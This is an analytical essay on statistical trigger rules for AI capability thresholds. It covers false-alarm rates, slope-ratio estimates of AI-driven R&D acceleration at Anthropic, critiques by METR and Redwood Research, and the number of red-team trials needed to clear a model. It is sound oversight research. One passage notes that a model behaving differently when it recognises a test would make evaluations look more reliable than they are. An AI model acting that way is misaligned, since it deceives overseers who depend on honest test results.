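The theorem applies only when the observations are independent, with one known distribution before the change and another after it. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky also consider Lorden's worst case too pessimistic. They prefer a criterion that averages over the earlier observations, for which no general solution was known when they wrote. Xie and colleagues report that, for a given rate of false alarms, the one-reading rule, which industrial engineers know as the Shewhart chart, is the most likely to raise the alarm at the very observation where the change occurs. A developer who expects large jumps between models,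 and who must decide about each model before release, may care more about immediate detection than about the average delay.

### A few dozen looks

Quickest detection developed in work on factories and sensors, which produce long streams of data. Xie and colleagues illustrate CUSUM with a small shift that begins at observation 500. With one alarm limit, CUSUM detects the shift 60 observations late, and with a limit half as high, it raises a false alarm at observation 112. At six models a year and one observation per model, a delay of 60 observations would last ten years.

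An average run length is hard to interpret on this scale. A rule with an average of 100 looks sounds safe for a developer who expects to test 30 models, but it has about a 26% chance of a false alarm within those 30. The calculation uses the fact that the wait for a false alarm is roughly exponential, which *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* establishes for CUSUM and related rules. The chance of a false alarm within *H* looks is then about

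*1 − exp(−H / average run length)*.

To keep the chance of a false trigger at 5% over 30 models, the average run length before a false trigger has to be about 585 models, or nearly a century at six models a year. A CUSUM rule tuned to that standard would take about nine models to detect a jump of one standard error and three to detect a jump of two.

*A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) applied a related rule to blood tests after heart attacks. Even with an average run length of 180 measurements before a false alarm, there was a 28% chance of one within the first 60. Reducing that chance to 5% required an average run length of about 1,203.

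Shared error can make the average run length misleading. If all the error comes from one permanent set of tasks, either the first look gives a false trigger or no look ever does. The average run length is then infinite, even though the first look has a real chance of giving a false trigger. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky note more generally that the average describes the risk fully only if the wait for a false alarm is at least approximately geometric, and they recommend limiting the chance of a false alarm within a window of fixed length.

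Song (2026), in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*, distinguishes three guarantees: a minimum average run length, a maximum chance of a false alarm within a given number of looks, and a maximum chance of a false alarm ever happening. The third implies the other two. The second is the most useful for a developer with a few dozen models still to test, because everyone can see which models it covers. *Practical properties of the CUSUM process* (2025) derives CUSUM limits of this kind for a fixed number of observations.

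The Bonferroni correction is cruder but works even when errors are shared. For 30 models and a total false-alarm risk of 5%, it allows each look a risk of about 0.17%. *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) uses the same reasoning to prove that if each look has at most a chance *α* of a false alarm, the average run length is at least *1/(2α) + 1/2*, about half of what independent errors would give. The guarantees hold only if *α* accounts for the uncertainty from the choice of tasks and for any bias in the scores.

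A developer that makes a promise about false triggers should also make one about missed crossings, for example by limiting the chance that the rule still hasn't triggered two models after the crossing. Both probabilities depend on how the true level changes from model to model, so the developer has to state the path it assumes. The running example does this for a steady rise.

### When a trigger may be withdrawn

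The next score after a trigger is often lower, even when the trigger was correct, because developers act on high scores, and high scores tend to contain some luck. On a fresh test, a model that has just set off the trigger will score below the threshold half the time if its true capability is exactly at the threshold, and 16% of the time if it is one standard error above.

A lower score from a successor is weaker evidence still, because it measures a different model. On the kernel task, for example, Opus 4.6 had a lower best speedup than Opus 4.5 despite being the better model. The trigger for an earlier model should stand whatever its successor scores, because people may still be using that model or may have stolen it.

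Testers have better grounds for withdrawal if they find a specific fault that explains the high score, such as leaked answers or a broken grader, or if they collect enough new evidence to pass a rule-out test on the same model. Anthropic's 2025 policy required something close to such a test for clearance. OpenAI can reopen a safety assessment when new data appear, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, but that alone doesn't settle how strong the new data must be.

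OpenAI assigns the burden of proof more clearly in its monitoring of AI agents during training. When the system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive. A capability trigger could work the same way, but allow weeks instead of minutes to make that determination.

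Ending a pause is a separate decision from withdrawing the trigger. OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August 2026 because it had put new safety and security requirements in place, and four days later it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. Anthropic similarly says in its current policy that it will keep its protections against the production of known chemical and biological weapons at least as robust over time.

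If a developer allows triggers to be withdrawn, using the same line to set and withdraw them causes frequent reversals. When a model's true level is exactly at the line, each new score is equally likely to fall on either side, so the model's status would change at half of all looks. Thermostats avoid this problem by switching the heating on at one temperature and off at a higher one. Similarly, the line for withdrawing a capability trigger should be lower than the line for setting it. If it is two standard errors lower, a model whose true level is exactly at the trigger line stays flagged for 44 looks on average.

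The gap between the trigger line and the lower line for clearing a model keeps some false triggers in force. If the gap is set at two standard errors, a model whose true score is one standard error below the trigger line has only a 16% chance of being cleared each time it is evaluated. Averaging four tests on fresh tasks halves the standard error, and therefore the gap. The same model's true score is then at the clearing line, and its chance of being cleared rises to 50%.

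Repeated attempts to clear a dangerous model raise the chance of clearing it by mistake, just as repeated tests before a trigger raise the chance of a false trigger. A developer should therefore fix the number of attempts in advance or count every result since the trigger, including the high ones.

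## Thresholds on the speed of AI progress

The trigger rules described so far compare a model's level of capability with a threshold. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is partly about speed, because the company wants to detect a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. Testers can estimate a level from one model, but they need two models to estimate a speed and at least three to notice that it has changed. Errors in the scores therefore distort estimates of speed, and of changes in speed, more than estimates of level.

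A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company takes to mean within a factor of five. It also meets the threshold if AI dramatically accelerates AI progress. Version 3.4 of the policy makes this second condition more precise. Anthropic looks for progress in aggregate capabilities at double the baseline rate, and also compares the recent rate with the fastest earlier rate that lasted at least three model generations. AI must be a plausible cause of the acceleration.

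### One score from hundreds of benchmarks

To measure aggregate progress, Anthropic needs a single number for each model. It adapted the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses item response theory, a method for comparing people who took different exams. The method gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* on the same scale. It assumes that the model's expected score on the benchmark is

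*1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))*,

where *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer then finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best reproduce all the known scores. The models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as enough shared benchmarks connect them.

Anthropic's version, the AECI, covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. To fix the scale, the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, is set at 130 points. Only a few models and benchmarks link the internal data to the public data, so AECI scores aren't comparable with Epoch's.

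Few benchmarks are hard enough to measure the newest models well. In the Claude Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic reports an AECI of 161.98 for the model, with a 95% interval from 158.20 to 169.00. It calculates such intervals by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. For a simple average, results from such subsets vary only half as much as results from entirely new sets of benchmarks would. If the same is roughly true of the AECI, the intervals should be about twice as wide when the index is used to estimate general capability rather than performance on this collection of tests.

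### The slope ratio for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic plots the AECI against time for each of its models that beat all the earlier ones. It chooses one model as a breakpoint, fits one straight line to the earlier part of the record and another to the later part, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A slope ratio of 2 means the index is rising twice as fast as before.

Anthropic introduced this measure in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, using each of the three preceding models as the breakpoint in turn. The slope ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with Opus 4.5 as the breakpoint, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with Opus 4.6. The 67.4 figure depends almost entirely on two models released two months apart, so an error of one point in the difference between their scores would change it by six points a year.

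Anthropic repeated the analysis without certain families of benchmarks and groups of models. It also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. The company considered the ratio relatively stable but wrote that the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and the method. The choice of benchmarks was its greatest source of uncertainty.

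### How one strong model can look like acceleration

An invented example shows why the breakpoint matters so much. Eight models arrive three months apart, and their scores rise by exactly 14 points a year. The ninth model scores 6 points above this trend. These numbers are close to the real ones: in its card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year. If the developer fits the two lines separately and includes the breakpoint model in both, the result is:

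| Breakpoint | Models on the later line | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Eighth model | 2 | 2.7 |
| Seventh model | 3 | 1.9 |
| Sixth model | 4 | 1.5 |

A single model above an otherwise steady trend can therefore produce ratios on both sides of 2.

Real scores also scatter around the trend. If their standard deviation is *σ* and the models arrive at times *tᵢ*, with average *t̄*, the standard error of a slope is

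*σ / √(Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)*.

With *σ* at 2 points, a slope from eight models spaced three months apart has a standard error of 1.2 points a year. For four models it is 3.6, for three it is 5.7, and for two it is 11.3, nearly as large as the slope. The error falls quickly because each new model adds a data point and lengthens the period the line covers.

A developer that chooses the breakpoint after seeing the scores makes false triggers more likely. Suppose the pace never changes in the example and the ninth model is an ordinary one. With the breakpoint fixed in advance at the seventh model, random scatter produces a ratio of 2 or more about 3% of the time. If the developer tries all three breakpoints and uses the largest ratio, the false trigger rate rises to about 15%. Using the smallest ratio would make real accelerations easier to miss. Anthropic published the range, which is more honest than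 picking one value, but a range from 1.86 to 4.3 doesn't show whether the ratio has reached 2.

Comparing the recent rate with the fastest earlier one prevents a return to an old burst of progress from counting as a new acceleration. But it also creates another bias, because the fastest measured stretch is fast partly by luck. The first eight models in the example form six overlapping stretches of three models, and the fastest stretch will on average look about 1.5 times as fast as the true pace, even though that pace never changed. If a rule required double the fastest earlier rate, the true pace would have to roughly triple to meet it.

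AI may also have sped up progress in the fastest earlier period. If each comparison uses the most recent fast period as its baseline, three successive increases of 40% would nearly triple the pace without any of them counting as a doubling. A baseline with fixed dates avoids this problem.

### How long it takes to confirm a new pace

After an unusually good model, a developer wants to know whether its successors will improve at the old pace from a higher starting point or twice as fast. The developer can't tell from the jump alone, and in the example has to estimate a new slope from the ninth model onwards and compare it with the slope of the first eight.

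| Successors to the ninth model | Time since the ninth model | Chance of detecting a doubled pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 months | 34% |
| 2 | 6 months | 78% |
| 3 | 9 months | 98% |

These figures assume a one-sided test at the 5% level, independent errors and a known amount of scatter. If luck raised the ninth model's score, the new slope starts too high and looks flatter than it is, so detection takes longer.

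Distinguishing a doubling from a slightly smaller acceleration is much harder. If the true ratio is 1.7, the developer would have only about an even chance of showing that it is below 2, even with an unlimited number of new models. New models don't lengthen the old record, so the baseline slope still has a standard error of 1.2 points a year, and doubling the slope for the comparison doubles that error.

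### Whether AI caused the acceleration

Anthropic uses the slope ratio to rule out acceleration caused by AI, reasoning that if overall progress hasn't sped up, AI hasn't sped it up. If progress has accelerated, the company investigates the cause, since more staff, better tools or more computing power could also be responsible.

The first step of this reasoning may fail, because AI could be contributing a great deal while other sources of progress decline, leaving the overall pace unchanged. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that internal use of recent models had been a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress. By that account, the pace would have fallen without AI, so a flat trend would not show that AI's contribution was small.

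Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview did not meet the threshold mainly because, in daily use, the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought that it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave even odds that it could after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic also gave four reasons for thinking that the bend in the trend did not reflect a doubling caused by AI.

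Anthropic's most direct evidence came from interviews with the people behind the advances it had identified, who had made them without significant help from the models then available. It acknowledged that this was also the evidence it could least support publicly, because the details are commercially sensitive. Outside reviewers received more information.

Anthropic also followed up early reports that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. The contributions were real but smaller or different than they first seemed, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out a human's idea. Anthropic acknowledged that checking only the positive claims was a source of bias, because it could have missed contributions that nobody reported.

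The third reason was timing. Anthropic argued that even if AI had caused the jump up to Mythos Preview, the help must have come from earlier models, not the one under assessment. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that this gets the implication backwards, because if weaker models had already caused a large acceleration, a stronger one should cause an even larger one. Redwood calls this a minor to moderate issue, but I think the objection is correct for a trigger meant to give early warning.

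The fourth reason concerned productivity. Technical staff at Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, based on the geometric mean of their answers. Anthropic replied that research also needs computing power to test ideas, so progress would speed up by less than a factor of 2. It estimated that for productivity gains to double the speed of progress, staff would have to be about 40 times as productive as they would be without AI, roughly ten times the level they reported.

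### From faster staff to faster progress

Redwood Research takes "four times as productive" to mean that AI helps as much as having every employee work at four times the speed on everything, including meetings and thinking. If staff work *S* times as fast and the computing power for experiments stays the same, it estimates that algorithmic research speeds up by a factor of about *S^0.55*. About two thirds of AI progress comes from such research and one third from larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. The overall speed-up is therefore

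*(2/3) · S^0.55 + 1/3*.

When *S* = 4, research goes about 2.15 times as fast and overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the speed of overall progress takes an *S* of about 5.3, far less than 40.

The result depends heavily on the exponent, and Redwood Research considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible.

| Exponent | Overall speed-up when staff work 4 times as fast | Staff speed needed to double overall progress |
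|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 21 times |
| 0.55 | 1.75 times | 5.3 times |
| 0.7 | 2.1 times | 3.7 times |

In this formula, Anthropic's figure of 40 would require an exponent of about 0.25, which is outside that range. Anthropic may be using a different model of progress, or its survey may measure something other than how fast staff work.

Redwood Research doesn't believe the survey result. Its best guess is that AI help was equivalent to staff working about 1.55 times as fast, which by the same formula speeds up overall progress by only about 18%. It criticizes Anthropic for publishing a number that would be alarming if true, without explaining the question or how much the company trusted the answers. METR, which tested Mythos 5.1 before its release, also suspected that staff had overestimated the effect of Mythos Preview.

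METR had already criticised Anthropic's use of surveys in its review of the company's February 2026 Risk Report. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. It objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and thought the report's argument did not account for the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

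### From a one-time jump to a disputed doubling

The next models seemed to support Anthropic's reading of the jump. The company releases the same model as Fable, with stricter safeguards, and as Mythos, for vetted users, so their capability scores are the same. Anthropic reported these results in September:

| Model | AECI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 159.46 | 156.30 to 165.46 |
| Opus 5 | 160.73 | 157.35 to 167.11 |
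| Mythos 5.1 | 161.98 | 158.20 to 169.00 |

All three were above the old trend by a similar margin. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had raised the whole trend line once, without speeding up later progress.

The scores are consistent with both this conclusion and a doubling. From Mythos 5 in June to Mythos 5.1 in September, the index rose by 2.5 points in 84 days, or about 11 points a year. If the errors were independent, the published intervals would give that slope a standard error of about 16 points a year. The real uncertainty is probably smaller because errors shared by the two models partly cancel, but it would have to be about half as large to exclude a pace of 28 points a year at the 95% level. Anthropic warned that its indicators lag and that a very recent acceleration would be hard to see in them.

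The estimates soon rose. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement) reports that Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5 in late September put the acceleration at 1.5 or more, and that the card for a Haiku model put it at about 1.7. Including more recent internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could still fit a one-time jump followed by a return to the old pace, but that the internal models rule this out. A speed trigger based only on released models can therefore fire late, by as long as the company holds back its best models.

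METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, after spending 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the 95% interval as 1.5 to 2.8. This is good evidence of some acceleration, but it doesn't establish whether the pace has doubled.

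*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, so the analysts' choices added more uncertainty than the interval shows. Including other companies' models reduced the ratio to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the acceleration is measurement error. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, which would make their progress look smaller in the comparison.

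Lorica writes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. METR thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025, which is consistent with Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview. Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations.

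Anthropic's private estimate was also close to the threshold. Its public Risk Report in August described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put the factor just below 2, thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, and still considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version, a value that no plausible measurement could distinguish from 2.

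In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. After reading her colleagues' assessment and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed. But in November Anthropic decided that its next model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet that threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to that decision, citing METR's estimate from a few days earlier.

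This dispute is partly about what has to double. If overall progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7 times the old rate. The threshold in the Mythos 5.1 card is a sustained doubling attributable to AI, so 1.7 falls short. If overall progress has to double and AI only has to be a plausible cause, the number to compare with 2 is 1.9, and METR's interval extends well above 2.

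## Choosing a trigger rule: the costs of error and the place of judgement

We can't tell from METR's estimate of 1.9 whether Anthropic has doubled its pace, but the company still has to decide what to do. Every developer with a score close to a threshold has the same problem. Measurement can at best give a probability that the model has crossed the threshold. How high that probability must be before the developer acts depends on how bad a false trigger would be compared with a missed crossing.

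### Acting on the odds

Let *p* be the probability, on all the evidence, that the model is at or above the threshold. Let *C_F* be the cost of a false trigger, such as a delayed release, and *C_M* the cost of a missed crossing, after subtracting what the safeguards would have cost anyway. A developer that acts loses *(1 − p) · C_F* on average through error, and one that does nothing loses *p · C_M*. Acting is cheaper when

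*p / (1 − p) > C_F / C_M*.

The left side is the odds that the model has crossed the threshold. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false trigger, the developer should act once the odds exceed 1 to 10.

| Cost of a miss, in false triggers | Act when the probability exceeds | Trigger line, in standard errors below the threshold | Successes on 50 tasks that call for action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 26 |
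| 10 | 9.1% | 1.34 | 21 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 2.33 | 17 |

The last column is for a threshold of 50% and treats every pass rate as equally likely before the test. None of the figures allow for growth between tests or for bias, so the safety margin has to cover both.

At a cost ratio of 100, false triggers become routine. A model two standard errors below the threshold has a 63% chance of setting off the trigger at each evaluation, compared with 2.3% if the trigger line is at the threshold. Any line implies a cost ratio, even though few developers would want to state one. Placing the line at the threshold treats both errors as equally bad, and placing it 1.64 standard errors lower implies a ratio of 19.

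The developer's beliefs before the test also matter, because Bayes' rule multiplies the earlier odds by the likelihood ratio of the new result. Suppose the developer already thought there was a 10% chance of a crossing, which is odds of 1 to 9. With a cost ratio of 10, the developer should apply the safeguards whenever the odds exceed 1 to 10. The safeguards should therefore be in place before any test is run, and the only change a test result could justify is lifting them.

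If the test set-up might hide a capability, failed tests can only lower the odds that the model has it so far. Suppose the odds start even, and there is a 1 in 20 chance that the testers' prompts and tools would completely hide the capability if the model had it. Then no number of failures can bring the odds below 1 to 20. Those odds are low enough to clear the model if a missed crossing is 10 times as bad as a false trigger, but not if it is 100 times as bad. Only better elicitation can lower them further.

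### How many clean results it takes

The same rule gives the number of trials a developer needs when the tests find nothing. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares a model that produces harmful output at some rate *h* with an acceptable model that does so half as often. After *n* trials without a single harmful output, the odds of the higher rate are multiplied by

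*[(1 − h) / (1 − h/2)]ⁿ*.

If the odds that the model has crossed the threshold start even, and a miss is *R* times as bad as a false trigger, the developer has to bring those odds down to 1/*R*, which takes about *2 · ln(R) / h* trials.

| Harm rate | Clean trials needed, cost ratio 10 | Clean trials needed, cost ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

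Treating a miss as ten times as bad only doubles the number of trials, because the number depends on the logarithm of the ratio, whereas making the harm ten times rarer multiplies the number by ten. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, enough to clear a model at a harm rate of 1 in 100 but not at 1 in 1,000. For a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, a clean run on a suite of 520 prompts lowers the odds by less than 3%.

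These numbers depend on several assumptions. If the developer starts from odds of 1 to 9 instead of even odds, the number of trials falls from 915 to about 480. Comparing the dangerous model with one that never produces harm, rather than one that produces it half as often, also cuts the number roughly in half. Kaur treats the trials as independent, but test writers often produce many prompts from one template, which raises the number needed. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, the usual correction raises 915 trials to about 1,740, though Kaur describes that correction as only a first approximation. The test prompts also have to resemble what real users and attackers would try, and running more trials can't guarantee that.

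Skilled red-teaming can provide the same evidence much faster. In one of Kaur's hypothetical examples, a team's campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Each failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine, and three failures in a row are enough for a cost ratio of 100. If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of safe models, each failure divides the odds by only 1.5, and the developer needs twelve. A campaign counts as one trial even if it includes a hundred prompts, because the expert chooses each prompt based on the last answer.

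To use this method, testers have to know how often their procedure succeeds against a model that has the capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build reference models for this purpose but almost never report the success rate. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test would make the procedure look more reliable than it is.

### When a rule-out test stops ruling anything out

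A fixed test can become less informative as models improve, as happened with Anthropic's rule-out tests for AI research. Mythos Preview passed the lines for four and eight hours of expert work on every task, and two of the three 40-hour lines. Anthropic concluded that the suite no longer provided evidence that the model was below the threshold. If both a borderline model and a dangerous one would pass a test, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, so a pass barely changes the odds that the model is dangerous.

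The decision therefore rested on experience from daily use of the model. Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Officer made a qualitative judgement from that experience, based on talking with employees and watching research progress. The company considered the judgement well informed but admitted that its basis was hard to explain to outsiders, because the model did very well on any task precise enough to serve as a formal test.

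Anthropic published examples of the model's failures. In one session, a user found four independent factual errors in a tutorial the model had written, even after asking it to check its facts. Anthropic found the examples by searching internal reports of problems, so they show what kinds of mistakes the model makes but not how often it makes them.

Anthropic's handling of the staff survey better illustrates the risk of relying on judgement. Anthropic suspected that fewer of the 18 respondents would have rated the model as equal to an entry-level researcher after a clarifying conversation, as had happened with the previous model, but it didn't hold those conversations this time. If a developer questions only the answers that point towards a crossing, its corrections will all make a crossing look less likely.

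A company can also reinterpret or revise the wording of a threshold. Anthropic acknowledged that on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many earlier models already gave "significant help" to expert teams seeking novel weapons, because they made those teams more productive. It judged that this reading missed the risk it cared about and said it would probably revise the text, which it did in May. That judgement may well have been right, but a company that interprets its own threshold after seeing a model's results could choose a reading under which the model remains below the threshold.

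### Safeguards without a confirmed crossing

Developers have often avoided the question of whether a model has crossed a threshold by applying the safeguards anyway. In May 2025, Anthropic activated stricter protections, aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons. It later said that in such cases models had clearly approached a threshold, but it could not tell whether they had passed it and had taken a precautionary approach.

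Mythos Preview was a similar case. More than a dozen experts rated how much the model would help someone develop a weapon, on a scale from 0 to 4. The median was 2, which Anthropic had decided would be a meaningful sign that the model could help people with basic training make known weapons. Anthropic still found it "hard to be confident" that the model had passed the threshold, but it applied real-time filters and access controls. For novel weapons, the rule required at least a third of the experts to give a rating of 4, and none did. Rules like these can be fixed in advance even though they use expert opinion.

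The restrictions OpenAI placed on Astra in August 2026 and the protections Google kept for Gemini 3.1 Pro were the same kind of precaution.

A false trigger is less burdensome if the developer can reuse existing safeguards, so the cost ratio rises and the developer should act at a lower probability of a crossing. For example, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), that model was the company's first general-purpose model with protections for High capability in cybersecurity, and its approach built on the one already in use for GPT-5.3 Codex.

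However, a company that acts early, while still uncertain, has a weaker case for persuading others. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would provide evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act, but it found that its own uncertainty made its case to them weak.

None of these decisions came with a target error rate. No developer appears to have published a maximum acceptable chance of a false trigger or a missed crossing, even for a single test.

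### The case for fixed rules and the case for judgement

If a policy names a test and a threshold, anyone who sees the score can check whether the developer kept its promise. The developer also makes the promise before it knows how much a particular release will be worth. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's old safety levels were meant to bind the company, so that it had to act even at great expense or admit that it had not. The 2026 policy instead relies on strong arguments that risks are low. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic itself decides which arguments are strong, and he thinks a company with enough at stake can always convince itself.

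Noise makes it easier to dismiss high readings. Suppose a model gets three independent readings, each one standard error above the threshold. If its true level were exactly at the threshold, a single reading at least that high would occur by chance 16% of the time, but three in a row only 0.4% of the time. A committee that discusses each reading as it arrives can reasonably dismiss each one as noise, even though noise is an unlikely explanation for all three together.

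Anthropic's first reason for its rewrite is that it's hard to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. It found fixed capability levels far more ambiguous than it had expected, and describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick, easy tests, so the company can't argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing them isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Apart from these measurement problems, Anthropic said that governments had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest security requirements alone.

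Another argument for the change is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare a crossing, which, as GovAI explains, could have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. A fixed rule may therefore only move the pressure elsewhere, since staff who can't argue about the response can still argue about the tasks, the scaffold or the meaning of a score. GovAI considers it better to be honest about constraints than to retain promises that the company wouldn't keep. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's new Risk Reports are more likely to be candid because they don't automatically block anything.

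GovAI's main reservation is that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Anthropic replied that no well-established organisations existed to review its reports more broadly. GovAI answered that a commitment to work with such organisations would encourage people to create them.

*Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* goes further, and its criticism of OpenAI shows that putting a number in a policy doesn't make the rule fixed. OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement refers to a fivefold acceleration that lasts several months, but OpenAI has not defined a generation of improvement or said how to compare one release with another. Even for the best-measured trend, the rate of efficiency gains in training algorithms, the 95% interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. With that much uncertainty, almost any result could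 be consistent with the threshold having been crossed or not. An outside body would have less reason to explain away a crossing, but it would have the same poor measurements.

A developer can keep most of the advantages of both fixed rules and judgement by setting different conditions for starting and ending precautions. A fixed rule determines when precautions begin, and staff may add more on any other evidence, such as a worrying red-team result. The developer removes precautions only if the model meets the conditions of a test specified in advance. Staff can therefore respond to risks that the fixed tests miss, but they can't cancel a trigger. If the model saturates every available rule-out test, so that none can show it lacks the capability, precautions stay in place by default. This approach produces more false triggers, which is tolerable only if the first precautions impose little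 burden.

### Matching the response to the odds

The cost-ratio rule applies to each possible response separately. Extra monitoring imposes little burden, so it makes sense even at low odds that the model has crossed the threshold, while a pause in development requires much higher odds. Suppose the cost ratio is 100 for monitoring, 10 for limiting a model to vetted users and 1 for a pause. On the 50-task test, the developer would start monitoring at 17 successes, restrict access at 21 and pause at 26. One lucky answer could then raise the response by at most one step.

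Graded responses also let a developer take the easy steps, cite them as proof of caution and never take the hard one. The policy therefore has to set in advance the odds that trigger each step, including the last.

Some precautions don't depend on a score. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a 14-day wait before the company uses any new frontier model to improve later ones. He also postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. A waiting period that applies to every model can't miss a crossing or be triggered by a false one, but it also delays the use of models that turn out to be harmless.

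### A less noisy number

OpenAI has proposed a different way out of the measurement problem. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Its logarithm is the average, over all the tokens in a sample, of

*−log P(next token | the text so far)*.

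A lower value means better prediction. If the logarithm is natural, a log-perplexity of 0.70 means that the model gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 50%.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, believes that surprising new capabilities come mainly from better prediction. He expects more transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and thinks current tests may not cover them. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his proposal for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Developers would agree not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a stated milestone. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

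Perplexity is attractive as a statistic because it needs no grader or scaffold, and every token contributes a continuous value instead of a pass or a fail. If the loss on single tokens had a standard deviation of 1.5 and the tokens were independent, a sample of a million would give a standard error of 0.0015. OpenAI's recent models have reached about 0.76, according to 杨 (2026) in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, so the gap to 0.70 would be 40 standard errors. The real error is larger because tokens from the same document are correlated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that OpenAI itself described its sample of unseen text as small.

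A harder problem is that perplexity may not track danger. It describes the model after its first stage of training and misses what developers add later. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although the company's models learned to reason in that time. A trigger based on perplexity alone would have registered hardly any of that progress.

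Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured this effect in 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, the index rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% interval 35% to 75%) of the pace of the best open models. If a perplexity limit matched a capability threshold exactly when developers adopted it, models at the limit would be about 6.9 points too capable a year later, and this shared error would keep growing. Ivanov doubts that the figure carries over directly to the leading companies' closed models. The error could grow faster if a perplexity limit pushed developers to put more effort into the later stages of training.

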